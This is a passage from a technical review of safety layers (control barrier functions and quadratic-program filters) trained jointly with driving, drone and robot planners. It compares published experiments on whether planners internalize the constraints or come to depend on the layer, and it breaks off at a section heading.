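Xiao and colleagues tested the system in closed loop, meaning that each command moved the simulated car and determined the next image. Comparing the system's commands with the expert's on recorded images would not show how small errors add up until the car reaches situations absent from the training data.

| Version | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
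|---|---|---|
| Without the barrier layer | 0.53 | 0.43 m |
| With the layer, positions estimated from images | 0.28 | 0.55 m |
| With the layer, true obstacle information | 0.03 | 0.61 m |

Adding the layer roughly halved the crash rate. Giving it true obstacle information instead of estimated positions eliminated about 25 of every 28 remaining crashes, so perception was the main weakness of the complete system.

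The crash rate generally rose with the size of the estimation errors, and most sharply with errors in the obstacle's sideways position. The form of the constraint explains why. It keeps the car outside a disk around the obstacle:

b = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²

Here Δs is the distance to the obstacle along the road, d and d_obs are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle, and r is the disk's radius. Suppose the car is in the lane centre and the obstacle is half a metre to the left. If the network wrongly places the obstacle half a metre to the right, an error of one metre, b has the same value, but steering left now appears to increase the margin. The layer's correction then steers the car towards the obstacle.

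These error statistics do not show whether joint training biased the estimates. Engineers could check for this by comparing estimated and true distances when the constraint is active. A bias caused by training would tend to shift the estimates in whichever direction brought the executed command closer to the expert's, whereas ordinary perception errors would scatter in both directions.

Better perception may close much of the gap. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports on filters that use features from vision networks already trained on other data. Some performed nearly as well as filters given the true states, and a few performed better. But if a filter's state is a set of learned features, engineers have no predicted distance to check against a measured one.

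In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues ran 1,000 lane-following episodes of up to 200 steps, with and without constraints on the distance from the lane centre. The constraints made deviations of more than a metre much less likely. They attribute this to the way CBFs push a car back after it crosses a limit. A camera-driven car will sometimes cross one because of estimation errors.

### What the version without the layer was

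The crash rate of 0.53 is ambiguous because Xiao and colleagues do not say how they produced the version without the barrier layer. They refer to "two models" and "different learning systems", which suggests that they trained a second network without the layer. But they also say that the paths diverge near the obstacle because the layer corrects an unsafe reference command, and in one road trial they call the version without the layer the reference control. This suggests that they used a single network and bypassed the layer.

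The code instructions include downloads for a trained BarrierNet and a trained state estimator, but not for a planner trained without the layer. This fits the second reading slightly better, although the published files may cover only some of the experiments.

If the comparison used two networks, it shows that the jointly trained system crashed less than an ordinary planner. The layer's corrections, better proposals or both could explain the improvement, and the result would not show how the jointly trained planner drives alone. If the comparison used one network with and without the layer, the planner crashed in more than half the runs once the layer was removed, even though it had trained with the layer and with direct supervision from an expert that avoided obstacles. Even then, only a comparison with a planner trained without the layer could show whether joint training had caused the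 weakness or had merely failed to correct it.

Other observations also suggest that the planner relied on the layer, whichever reading is correct. The executed command tended to differ from the nominal command when the car was close to an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues regard this as the layer working as intended, but they also say that better reference commands and CBF parameters would be needed to avoid the difference. The planner had therefore not learned to propose commands that the layer would leave unchanged.

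The layer may have changed a safe command because it was stricter than necessary or because it had misjudged the obstacle's position, so a departure from the nominal command does not prove that the command would have caused a crash. Separating these cases would require testing each nominal command against the obstacle's true position with fixed gains.

Xiao and colleagues plotted the two gains of the obstacle constraint for two BarrierNets from separate training runs, and the gains followed different patterns as the car passed the obstacle. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which many combinations of proposal and gain fit the same data. The gains from one training run may therefore be a poor guide to those from another.

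### A Lexus in the snow

Xiao and colleagues then installed the trained models in a full-size Lexus and drove it on rural roads at a test site. The roads were icy, with snow beside them, and reflected sunlight made their edges hard to see even for people. The models steered from camera images alone. A differential GPS, accurate to about a centimetre, recorded the car's path.

Most of the obstacles were virtual, to avoid collisions. The researchers used the GPS position and a site map to insert them into the camera image at the right place on the road. This tests the whole chain from pixels to steering, though an inserted car may be easier or harder for the network to recognize than a real one. They ran only a few trials with a real parked car.

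In sharp left and right turns, the car was more likely to leave the road without the lane-keeping constraints. Xiao and colleagues also show two cases of obstacle avoidance. In one, the car avoided the obstacle with and without the barrier layer, but it left more room with the layer. In the other, the reference command failed to avoid the car ahead, and the layer's correction took the Lexus past it.

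The second case is the most direct evidence from a real car of reliance on the layer, because the safe outcome on that approach depended on the correction. The first case shows that the layer can also change commands that were already good enough. We can't tell from one example of each how often either happens, and Xiao and colleagues present the road trials as a qualitative comparison, without crash rates.

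The ice also made the trials demanding because the tyres slipped sideways. The vehicle model in the layer calculates the car's direction of travel from its steering angle, as if this never happened. After one obstacle, the Lexus returned to the road only slowly, with the steering at its left limit, because the tyres were slipping in the deep snow at the roadside. The layer's guarantee does not cover such conditions, so the successful runs show that the system tolerated some error in its model, but they do not show how much it could tolerate.

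### Several barrier layers in one planner

*ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) replaces the single QP with several, called heads, and the car executes a weighted average of their commands. The weights are trainable and nonnegative, and they sum to one. The heads can all receive the same image, or each can receive a different part of it, such as the left or right lane boundary. Xiao and colleagues hoped that averaging would make the commands steadier when the input is noisy.

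Averaging preserves safety because each barrier condition is linear in the command. In the car-following example, a head with a gain of 1 limits acceleration to −0.56 m/s² and a head with a gain of 2 limits it to 1.67 m/s². With equal weights, the average is 0.56 m/s², which is the limit for a gain of 1.5. For a higher-order constraint, only the last gain can differ between heads, because if the earlier gains differed, each head would enforce its last condition on a different intermediate function.

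Xiao and colleagues trained ABNet with the squared error of the commands, using the differentiable solver from OptNet to pass gradients through the QPs. They could train all the heads at once or train each separately and combine them afterwards. They also mention adding losses on the reference commands, but do not say whether the driving experiments included these losses.

Each model had 100 test runs in VISTA, with a car parked between 0.1 and 1.5 metres from the lane centre as the obstacle. A second test added random noise, with half the magnitude of the image values, to every image.

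| Model | Crashed | Passed the obstacle | Crashed with noise | Passed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6% | 94% | 31% | 69% |
| Layer with fixed gains | 4% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
| Single BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 23% | 37% |
| ABNet, 10 heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The single BarrierNet had a low crash rate but a serious fault. In 64 of the 100 runs without added noise, the car avoided a crash but didn't get past the obstacle, because it braked hard and often became stuck behind it. The expert in the training data drove around obstacles, and the plain network usually did the same. The model with fixed gains also braked and seldom got past. The stopping therefore seems to come from the barrier layer, or from what the planner learned while training with it, rather than from the data. A test with the layer removed would have helped to separate these two causes, but Xiao and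 colleagues show only the executed commands.

With noisy images, the layer with fixed gains crashed in 1 per cent of runs and the single BarrierNet in 23 per cent. Xiao and colleagues explain that badly learned gains can make violations between updates worse. BarrierNet's trainable gains let it brake less cautiously, but they are computed from the image, so noise can change how strict the layer is from one moment to the next.

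The simulator may have supplied the layers with true positions. The description of the driving models lists outputs for commands but no network that estimates distances, and Xiao and colleagues name accurate state estimation as an unsolved limitation of the method. If the layer with fixed gains had relied on estimates from the noisy images, it would probably have crashed more often, but its crash rate did not rise. The single BarrierNet's 3 per cent without noise also equals the 2022 result with true obstacle information.

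If so, the plain network drove from images while its competitors had the obstacle's exact location, and ABNet's perfect score shows how well the planner and layers can work when perception is not a problem. Zero crashes in 100 runs is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 3 per cent. ABNet had more heads than the single BarrierNet, and therefore more trainable parameters. Its steering around obstacles could result from better proposals, better gains or the averaging.

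The plain network's result is also relevant to the earlier puzzle. It crashed in 6 per cent of runs, whereas the 2022 version without the layer crashed in 53 per cent after training on a data set of about the same size. The 2022 test may have been harder. But if the tests were similar, the 2022 figure seems more likely to have come from a jointly trained planner with its layer switched off than from an ordinary planner.

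Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies*, added a different kind of constraint to camera-based driving: control Lyapunov functions, which require a measure of error to shrink over time. The ABNet comparison includes several BarrierNet policies merged using the uncertainty method from that paper. The merged policies crashed in 2 per cent of runs without noise and 24 per cent with it, so merging alone did not prevent crashes.

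A later version, *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), builds the barriers into an explicit formula and again includes camera-based driving among its tests. A formula can save computing time and make training easier, but it does not by itself change what the planner learns. For a single acceleration, the ordinary QP already amounts to a formula, and still no gradient passes through it to an unsafe proposal.

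### Racing with a layer that passes no gradients

In *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023) include a safety layer in the training loop without backpropagating through it. One network turns a camera image and measured speeds into a steering angle and a target speed. A second network estimates the car's sideways position, its heading and the curvature of the track. A QP uses those estimates to keep the car within the lane boundaries and its heading within a fixed range.

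An expert controller with full sensor data drives the first lap, and the two networks train on the recording. The learned planner then drives, while the expert supplies the command it would have given in each situation. The networks train again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. This method, called DAgger, gives the planner examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

The first network's loss compares its proposal directly with the expert's command, and the second's compares its estimates with measured states. Kalaria and colleagues describe no loss on the QP's output. The layer therefore affects training only by changing where the car goes, and training does not reward shifting a predicted position to make a constraint look satisfied.

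To account for uncertain estimates, Kalaria and colleagues run each network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and treat the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. The constraint must hold with a probability of 95 per cent, so a wider spread leads to more cautious driving. An error that all the runs share does not show up in the spread. The constraints are also soft, and the penalty for changing a command rises when the runs agree on it. The layer may therefore do less to correct a planner that is consistently wrong.

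Tests of the system used the CARLA simulator and a 1/10-scale car on a real track with a lane about 0.8 metres wide. The car learned to follow either the centre of the lane or the racing line, which allows faster laps but runs close to the boundaries. In each test, the planner first drove for a few iterations without the safety layer.

| Test | Layer first used | First full lap with the layer | First full lap without it |
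|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, centre line | Iteration 3 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 7 |
| CARLA, racing line | Iteration 5 | Iteration 6 | Iteration 10 |
| Small car, centre line | Iteration 4 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 6 |
| Small car, racing line | Iteration 4 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 9 |

In three of the four tests, the car completed a lap as soon as the layer was switched on. In CARLA, for example, the planner without the layer lasted 37 seconds of a 71-second lap at iteration 3, while the planner with the layer finished the lap. The two versions had presumably trained on the same data up to that point, so the difference was probably due to the layer itself. Completing a lap then gave the planner examples from the whole track, while the version without the layer kept leaving the track and collected examples from only part of it.

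The planner also seems to have improved in later iterations. On the racing line in CARLA, the car with the layer had a mean deviation of 2.17 on its first full lap and 0.44 five iterations later, when the car without the layer was still at 1.16. The layer's constraints cover the lane boundaries and the heading but contain no information about the racing line. The layer can keep the car from straying too far, but the closer tracking probably came mostly from improvements in the planner's proposals.

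Kalaria and colleagues also mapped the image regions that influenced the small car's steering and speed, and found that the markings at the edge of the track contributed most. The planner's proposals therefore depended on the boundaries that the layer was meant to enforce, which is necessary for internalizing the constraint but not sufficient. Kalaria and colleagues did not report how large the corrections were in later laps, or test the planner trained with the layer on a lap without it. Each result also comes from a single sequence of training runs, so the exact number of iterations saved is uncertain.

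Collecting data more safely did not require differentiating the QP, and the direct labels avoided the problem of the missing gradient at an active constraint. But the method needs an expert that can label new situations during training, using sensors the finished car will not have. Providing one is practical on a mapped racetrack but harder on public roads, where neither this small car nor the Lexus drove.

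## Tests of the planner's own commands, with and without the layer

In nearly all the driving experiments described so far, the jointly trained planner drove with its safety layer on. Researchers have to switch the layer off to find out what the planner itself has learned, and they need an ordinary planner for comparison.

### Two planners, each tested twice

A complete experiment trains one planner jointly with the layer and another alone, then tests each with and without the layer. Both planners need the same network architecture, data and amount of training.

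Testing the jointly trained planner with and without the layer shows how much of the system's safety comes from the layer. Finding out how joint training affected the planner itself also requires testing an ordinary planner without the layer. For example, if the jointly trained planner crashes in 30 per cent of runs without the layer, joint training has helped if the ordinary planner crashes in 50 per cent, but has done harm if it crashes in 10 per cent. A fourth test, of the ordinary planner with the layer added, shows what joint training gains over a post-hoc filter.

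| Outcome | Jointly trained planner after the layer is removed | Compared with an ordinary planner, both without the layer | Ordinary planner with the layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalization | Hardly changes | Safer | Needs more corrections than the jointly trained planner |
| Dependence | Equally skilled, but violates constraints where the layer used to act | No safer, perhaps less safe | Needs about as many corrections, or fewer |
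| Mutual adaptation | Worse at the task itself | Worse at the task | Worse at the task than the jointly trained planner with its layer |

Poor results in the last column can also have a simpler cause, because removing the layer can take the car into states that the planner never learned to handle. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) describes the reverse case with an example from imitating drivers, where adding a layer only at test time can lead to such states. A drop in task performance therefore suggests mutual adaptation but doesn't prove it.

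Researchers can record the correction size and the proposal violation rate in all four tests. With the layer off, they can calculate each correction without applying it, as Xu and Alrifaee did.

If the planner is deterministic and starts from the same state, the runs with and without the layer are identical until the first correction, so a run with no corrections would have gone the same way without the layer. But most runs may contain a correction even if the violation rate per step is low. If 1 per cent of proposals violated a constraint, independently of each other, fewer than 1 per cent of runs with 500 steps would contain no correction. In practice, corrections cluster around hazards, so more runs would have none, but counting the runs with corrections as well as the steps is still useful.

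A planner that passes the removal test is still not guaranteed to be safe. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) uses a similar design for a robot moving through a crowd. It compares an ordinary policy with one trained on a CBF-based reward, each with and without the same QP, in 500 episodes per condition and crowd size. It argues that such a reward may improve a policy's observed behaviour without certifying the policy as safe.

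### Training behind a filter, with and without a safety reward

For CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues ran most of this experiment on a simple simulated task in which an agent must reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The agent's command is its velocity, so it can stop or turn at once. They trained planners by reinforcement learning with a CBF filter, a safety reward, both, or neither.

The safety reward applies to the planner's proposal and has two parts. The first is a penalty proportional to how far the proposal violates the barrier condition. The second grows with the size of the correction, up to a fixed maximum. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random environments.

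| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or safety reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The two planners trained behind the filter performed almost identically with it on, but their success rates differed by 54 percentage points with it off. The planner trained with only the filter did worse without it than the planner trained with no protection, probably because the unprotected planner lost reward for its collisions in training, while the filter prevented the other from colliding at all.

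Most of what the planner learned about safety seems to come from the reward. When tested without the filter, the planner trained with both the reward and the filter had a success rate of 92.7 per cent, compared with 91.9 per cent for the planner trained with the reward alone. That difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion, at 91.7 against 87.6 per cent, so training with the filter may help more in difficult conditions. But they give only one figure per method, so some of this gap could reflect variation between training runs.

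Yang and colleagues are largely right to say that the planner trained with both internalized safety, but it still failed more often without the filter (7.3 per cent of environments) than with it (1.0 per cent).

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with both the filter and the reward, then ran it without the filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it had caught its feet when running a policy trained without the CBF terms. The tests show that a real robot can operate without the filter used in training, but they report no failure rates for these tests and did not test a humanoid trained with the filter alone.

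### A drone that could not fly without its filter

In their study of filtering during training, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reported all four results for a simulated four-rotor drone. Their filter looks further ahead than a CBF. Fifty times a second, it looks 20 steps ahead and checks that the drone can still reach a set of states where a backup controller keeps it safe. If the drone can't, the filter makes the smallest correction that lets it do so.

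The researchers changed training in three ways. The filter corrected every proposal, the reward included the correction penalty, and each episode started from a state that the filter could keep safe. Together, these changes gave the best return with the filter on and cut violations during training from 82.8 per cent of steps to about 0.2 per cent. A few violations remained because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints.

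The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but its position limits were 5 per cent smaller than the figure. Following the path exactly would break these limits, so the planner had a constant incentive to violate them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states. The highest possible return was 250, and the returns in the table exclude all penalties.

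| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

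The version that scored best with the filter on was almost useless without it. Its return without the filter was 31.2, which is what a drone would earn by staying about a metre from its target point throughout the flight, compared with about 28 centimetres with the filter on.

A penalty of 10 prevented this collapse and reduced the return with the filter on by less than 2 per cent, while a penalty of 100 reduced it by more than 5 per cent. The return with the filter on therefore gives little indication of whether the planner can fly without the filter. Tuning the penalty to maximize that return would have selected a planner that could not fly without it.

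The collapse affected the task itself, which fits mutual adaptation better than simple dependence. A drone also has to keep stabilizing itself, so one bad command can take it into states that never occurred with the filter in place, where later commands may be worse. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Without the filter, even the heavily penalized planners violated the constraints, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. A return of 210.7 in both tests therefore shows that the planner kept its flying skill, but not that it had fully learned the limits. The return also varied more between flights without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 instead of 14.

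The researchers flew a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, five times with each of several planners. The best planner trained with the filter scored 316.1 out of a possible 375, compared with 263.5 for an ordinary planner and 311.7 for an ordinary planner trained with a violation penalty. They report no results from the real drone with the filter off. They recommend keeping the filter on, even after training with a penalty.

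### Imitation through a differentiable layer

Those filters were part of the environment, and the planners learned from rewards. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate an expert, with gradients passing through the layer, a setup closer to that of the driving systems. Their planner flies a simulated drone through indoor mazes. It receives 32 distance measurements from a laser scanner, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint, and it proposes an acceleration in two dimensions.

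At each time step, the safe accelerations form an ellipse, chosen to keep the drone in a mapped region free of walls. The layer starts at the centre of the ellipse and takes ten fixed calculation steps towards the safe acceleration nearest the proposed one. Every intermediate result is safe, so the layer can stop after any number of steps. Once its coefficients are set, the layer uses only additions and multiplications, so it can run as part of the network.

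The expert is a predictive controller that has access to the map, and its commands also lie inside the ellipse. The training loss is the squared error of the executed command plus 0.1 times the squared error of the proposal. Findeisen and colleagues added the second term because the gradient through the layer can vanish. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary planner on its proposals alone, with the same initial weights, data and number of updates, which makes the test fairer than most.

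Each entry below gives how many of the 108 flights reached the goal and how many hit a wall. The rest ran out of time.

| Training examples | Trained with layer, tested with | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained without, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

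Removing the layer from the jointly trained planner reduced the number of arrivals by 24 to 36 at every data size. This caused few collisions; the planner mostly failed by getting stuck or flying too slowly. Without the layer, it also reached the goal less often than the ordinary planner at every data size. This is the pattern expected if the planner and layer adapted to each other during training.

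One flight shows how such adaptation can work. When Findeisen and colleagues added the layer to the ordinary planner, the drone stopped before a bend. The layer changed the planner's proposal to zero acceleration, and because the drone stood still, the planner received the same measurements and repeated its proposal. In the same state, the jointly trained planner asked for a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two directions, this proposal kept enough forward acceleration after correction to move the drone.

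Joint training helped most with the smallest data set, where it raised arrivals with the layer on from 60 to 102. With more data, adding the layer after training worked slightly better. A planner that copied the expert perfectly would bring both parts of the joint loss to zero and need no corrections, so the difference comes from imperfect learning. When a constraint is active, the part of the proposal's error that points across the boundary receives only the direct gradient, at a tenth of the weight it has in the ordinary planner's loss.

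These numbers are less precise than they would be with 108 independent flights. The flights used six mazes, six starting states and three training runs. Every count in the table is a multiple of six, so the starting state apparently made no difference to the outcome for a given maze and training run. That leaves about 18 independent results per entry, and the drop from 102 arrivals to 78 corresponds to a drop from 17 to 13. All six collisions came from one bend and one training run.

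Even with the full data set, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals. But in a separate check of one trained policy, half of the unsafe proposals were within about 2 per cent of the boundary, measured from the centre of the ellipse. The ellipse is stricter than necessary, so a proposal can break its limit without leading to a collision. A planner can therefore have a high proposal violation rate and still avoid walls without the layer.

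Before training, when its weights were random, the planner hit a wall in every flight without the layer. With the layer, it never hit a wall, but it never reached the goal either.

### Two more drones and two readings of internalization

Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer from a trained policy that flew a quadrotor through a vertical loop (a powerloop). They concluded that the policy "has not simply internalized the hard safety constraint" but had learned to perform the task through the layer. When they instead added the layer to a policy trained without it, the drone tracked its path much less accurately than it did under the policy trained with the layer.

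Each comparison covers 1,000 episodes but only one trained policy, which the researchers chose because it tracked best among ten. They also trained the joint policy starting from the one without joint training, so some of the improvement in tracking could come from the additional training.

Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *CALOS*. They trained a quadrotor behind a QP that limits roll and pitch to 60 degrees and requires the drone's rotation and tilt error to decrease over time. When they switched the layer off, the mean sideways error on the training path was 0.067 metres, practically the same as the 0.069 metres with the layer. An ordinary planner's error was 0.157 metres. On an unfamiliar circular path, the error was 0.041 metres without the layer, 0.042 metres with it and 0.165 metres for the ordinary planner.

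Cesareo and colleagues' results support the claim that the policy had learned to track the path without the layer, but not their broader claim that it had internalized the constraint boundaries. They do not report how far the drone tilted with the layer off, so the test does not show whether it respected the 60-degree limit. Ignoring air resistance, the drone needs a tilt of only about 18 degrees to follow the circle steadily, so it could track the circle well without having learned anything about the limit.

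This result may differ from the collapse of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone because the constraint mattered less often here. Their figure of eight repeatedly led the drone out of the permitted space, while steady flight on the circle stays far from the tilt limit. A planner has more opportunity to become dependent on a layer that corrects it throughout the task. The two studies also differ in their filters, rewards and drones, so this explanation is a guess.

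### Robots carrying a shared load

SAGE's finite-penalty map directly addresses the missing gradient, which makes Li and colleagues' measurements of the raw proposals especially useful. Their experiments use robots rather than cars. In nine simulated scenarios, three robots carry a shared object through gates, corridors and a maze. A separate decision tree proposes each robot's motion, and a joint QP corrects all the proposals.

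Li and colleagues compared the map with a second training method, TALO, which makes the separate updates to the three carriers more consistent with the team's objective. The full SAGE system uses both. All versions except the first used the QP during training and testing.

| Training | Success rate | Collision steps per 1,000 | Loads dropped | Proposal violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | Not measured |
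| Filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| Filter and TALO | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Filter and finite-penalty map | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
| Full SAGE | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

The filter prevented almost all collisions, but the carriers completed fewer tasks and dropped the load more than twice as often. A correction to one carrier changes the forces on the others, which may explain some of the drops. The map restored the success rate and roughly halved the proposal violation rate.

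TALO also lowered the violation rate, though it does not target violations. When Li and colleagues combined TALO with the map, the rate was slightly higher than with the map alone. The rates varied widely between evaluation runs, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points for the plain filter and 5.7 for the map, so small differences mean little.

During training, the map also reduced the correction between proposal and execution by 85.2 per cent. This figure overstates what the decision trees learned, because the map moves a proposal towards the safe side before the QP receives it. With a penalty coefficient κ of 6, for example, the map would remove 86 per cent of the excess over a single constraint even if the trees had learned nothing. Random exploration complicates the real calculation, but much of the reduction could have come from the map.

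Training with the map improved the trees' proposals even when they were deployed without it. The violation rate fell from 0.29 to 0.21 (about 28 per cent), and the average correction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 in the carriers' scaled units of motion (about 38 per cent). Li and colleagues describe this as "partial internalization", which seems right, since the planner kept some of the improvement but about one proposal in five still violated a constraint.

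The violation rate fell by 49 per cent in training but by only 28 per cent at deployment. The map's direct effect cannot explain this difference, because the training rate is based on the trees' raw proposals. But the map and the random exploration change which commands the carriers execute, and therefore which situations they reach. The trees may have made better proposals in those situations than in the ones they met at deployment.

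Li and colleagues never switched off the QP for a planner that had trained with it. Their violation rates therefore describe only situations that the QP allowed. They also did not measure the violation rate of the planner trained without a filter, so it is unclear whether filtering by itself made the proposals safer or less safe. Their physical trials, in which two humanoid robots and a person carried a board, also included the QP and tested whether the whole system works.

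### Filters that stayed on or faded out

*FAITH* trains the planner with only the task reward and no safety reward. A simulated humanoid with the learned filter stayed out of protected areas in 99.95 per cent of walking episodes and earned 97 per cent of the return of a humanoid without a filter. The unfiltered humanoid stayed out in 80.37 per cent of episodes, but it used a separately trained policy, so the comparison did not test the same planner with its filter removed.

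In another *FAITH* experiment, a simulated car circled within a limited area. Policies trained without the filter affecting the car's motion averaged a return of 9.0 with the filter on, compared with 19.2 for policies trained with it. New policies trained with an already finished filter reached 18.5 with no violations. The filter therefore worked with policies it was not trained alongside, although each new policy still had to train with it. *FAITH* does not test what the policies would do without the filter, and its task reward gives them no direct incentive to propose safe actions.

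Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, found signs that a planner can learn more when trained with a harsher filter. They trained planners for a simulated aircraft and for a car that changes lanes and follows other vehicles. One override looked for a safe command close to the planner's proposal. A simpler one replaced every unsafe proposal with a fixed safe manoeuvre, which for the car meant braking at a known rate and steering parallel to the road.

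In the aircraft, the simpler override made larger changes than the alternatives but intervened less often, and the planner earned about as much reward with it. Squires and colleagues suggest that the planner had learned to avoid the override because its effects were so large. This fits the earlier argument that reward alone can favour safe proposals if unsafe ones lead to needlessly drastic corrections. In the car, the planner earned more reward with the override that stayed closer to the proposal, and Squires and colleagues do not claim that the planner learned to avoid the simpler one.

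Their ordinary car planner learned some safety rules without an override. It avoided running off the road or getting dangerously close to the car ahead, because either ended the episode and prevented it from earning more reward. It often exceeded the speed limit and followed other cars more closely than recommended, neither of which affected its reward. Squires and colleagues counted no safety violations with their overrides, but did not remove an override after training.

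Designers who want to do without the filter can also withdraw it gradually during training. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) does this with a method called CBF Decay. Its agent first learned to reach a goal under the filter's protection and later learned to avoid obstacles. By the end of training, the filter intervened in almost no steps. An agent trained without the filter still failed to reach the goal when the filter was added after training.

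The falling number of interventions is encouraging, but it shows learning only if interventions are counted against the original constraint, because a filter that is fading out will intervene less even if the agent's proposals stay the same. Withdrawing the filter gradually does expose the agent to dangerous states that a constant filter would keep it from encountering, which addresses the gap in the training data that Gadipudi and colleagues described.

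### How far the results apply to cars

There appears to be no published test in which a jointly trained driving planner was clearly run without its safety layer. Xiong and colleagues tested their jointly trained chassis planner only with its layer. The version of the camera-driven BarrierNet that crashed in 53 per cent of runs may have been a jointly trained planner with its layer removed, but it could equally have been a separately trained network. Xu and Alrifaee ran their cars without a filter, but those planners had learned from barrier-based rewards and had never been trained with a layer in place.

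The evidence from other robots is strongest where it matches the theory. With an exact layer, training does not push the planner's unsafe proposals back inside the limit, and both planners trained with little or no pressure to keep their proposals safe did badly when Yang et al. and Pizarro Bejarano et al. removed the filter. This reasoning does not depend on the type of robot, so a driving planner that learns only from its executed commands probably has the same weakness wherever the constraint is often active.

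However, most jointly trained driving planners, including Xiong and colleagues' planner and the 2022 BarrierNet, also learn from direct labels. Findeisen and colleagues' drone is the closest comparison because it also imitates an expert, but its direct loss has only a tenth of the weight of the loss on the executed command. Xiong and colleagues' planner would therefore probably keep more of its skill without the layer than the drone did. It is harder to predict whether the planner would also respect the tyre and handling limits, since it could exceed them while following the path accurately.

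The effect is unlikely to be the same size in cars. A quadrotor that stops stabilizing itself may tumble, whereas a slow car can usually brake and stop, so the collapse in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiment may overstate the risk in city traffic. Yang and colleagues' simulated agent could change its velocity instantly, but a car at motorway speed has to start braking long before it reaches the minimum gap. A planner that had learned to leave braking to the layer could therefore fail more often than their agent did. Cameras also add errors that few of these experiments included.

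None of the removal tests used a layer whose barrier gain was trained jointly with the planner. Researchers would have to score such a test by the actual gap to the car ahead, because the proposal violation rate depends on the learned gain.

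## What happens when the layer is retuned or replaced

After training, engineers can change a safety layer's barrier gains or constraint, give it another vehicle's data, or replace it. A barrier layer's guarantee depends on its constraint and vehicle model, not on the planner, so the guarantee can still hold after a change even if much of what the planner learned no longer works.

| Change | What remains of the guarantee | What training may no longer supply |
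|---|---|---|
| New gains | The rule holds if the brakes can deliver the new commands | The expert's timing and strength of braking |
| New constraint | The new rule holds for a car that already satisfies it | Proposals and gains that suit the rule |
| New vehicle | The rule holds once the layer's model matches the vehicle | Proposals that suit the vehicle |
| Different layer | Only what the new layer guarantees by itself | Proposals that work well after correction |

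### New gains in the trained car

In the car-following example, the gap is 40 metres and the margin b is 4 metres. After training, the planner proposes +1 m/s² and the layer has a gain of 0.8, so the car brakes at 1 m/s². Suppose engineers now change the gain while the planner still proposes +1 m/s².

| Gain | First executed command | Hardest braking | Time of hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.67 m/s² | 1.67 m/s² | At once |
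| 0.8 | −1 m/s² | 1.30 m/s² | After 0.8 s |
| 2 | +1 m/s² | 1.75 m/s² | After 1.1 s |

With a gain of 2, the limit is +1.67 m/s², so the layer leaves the proposal unchanged and the car speeds up towards its leader. Less than a tenth of a second later, the limit drops below the proposal and the layer overrides it. The guarantee still covers this car, as it would under any positive gain.

The guarantee assumes, however, that the brakes can do what the layer commands. Suppose ice limits braking to 1.5 m/s². With a gain of 0.8, the car never has to brake harder than 1.30 m/s², and it keeps the minimum gap. With a gain of 2, it reaches the braking limit after 0.7 seconds, when the gap is about 1 metre above the minimum. Although the car brakes fully from then on, the gap falls 35 centimetres below the minimum.

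Lowering a gain can void the guarantee for some constraints, even though it sounds cautious. The earlier rule of a 10-metre minimum gap needs two gains. Lowering the first from 0.2 to 0.1 during the drive can make the intermediate function ψ₁ negative, and the theorem then no longer applies. Engineers would have to check ψ₁ before making the change.

Loosening the gain also shows more about the planner than tightening it. At a gain of 0.5, the car brakes at 1.67 m/s² whether its planner proposes +1 m/s² or has learned to propose −1 m/s². At a gain of 2, the car with the first planner accelerates, while the car with the second still brakes as the expert did. A retuning test for dependence on the layer should therefore loosen it, preferably in a simulator.

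No published driving study seems to have retuned or replaced a safety layer after training it jointly with a planner. Xu and Alrifaee come close by varying the threshold in their barrier-based reward, but they appear to have trained a new planner for each setting. Total reward varied less across settings with the barrier-based reward (standard deviation about 1.1) than with rewards based on distance (3.3) or time to collision (3.7). This doesn't show how an already trained planner performs when its safety layer is retuned.

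### A new constraint

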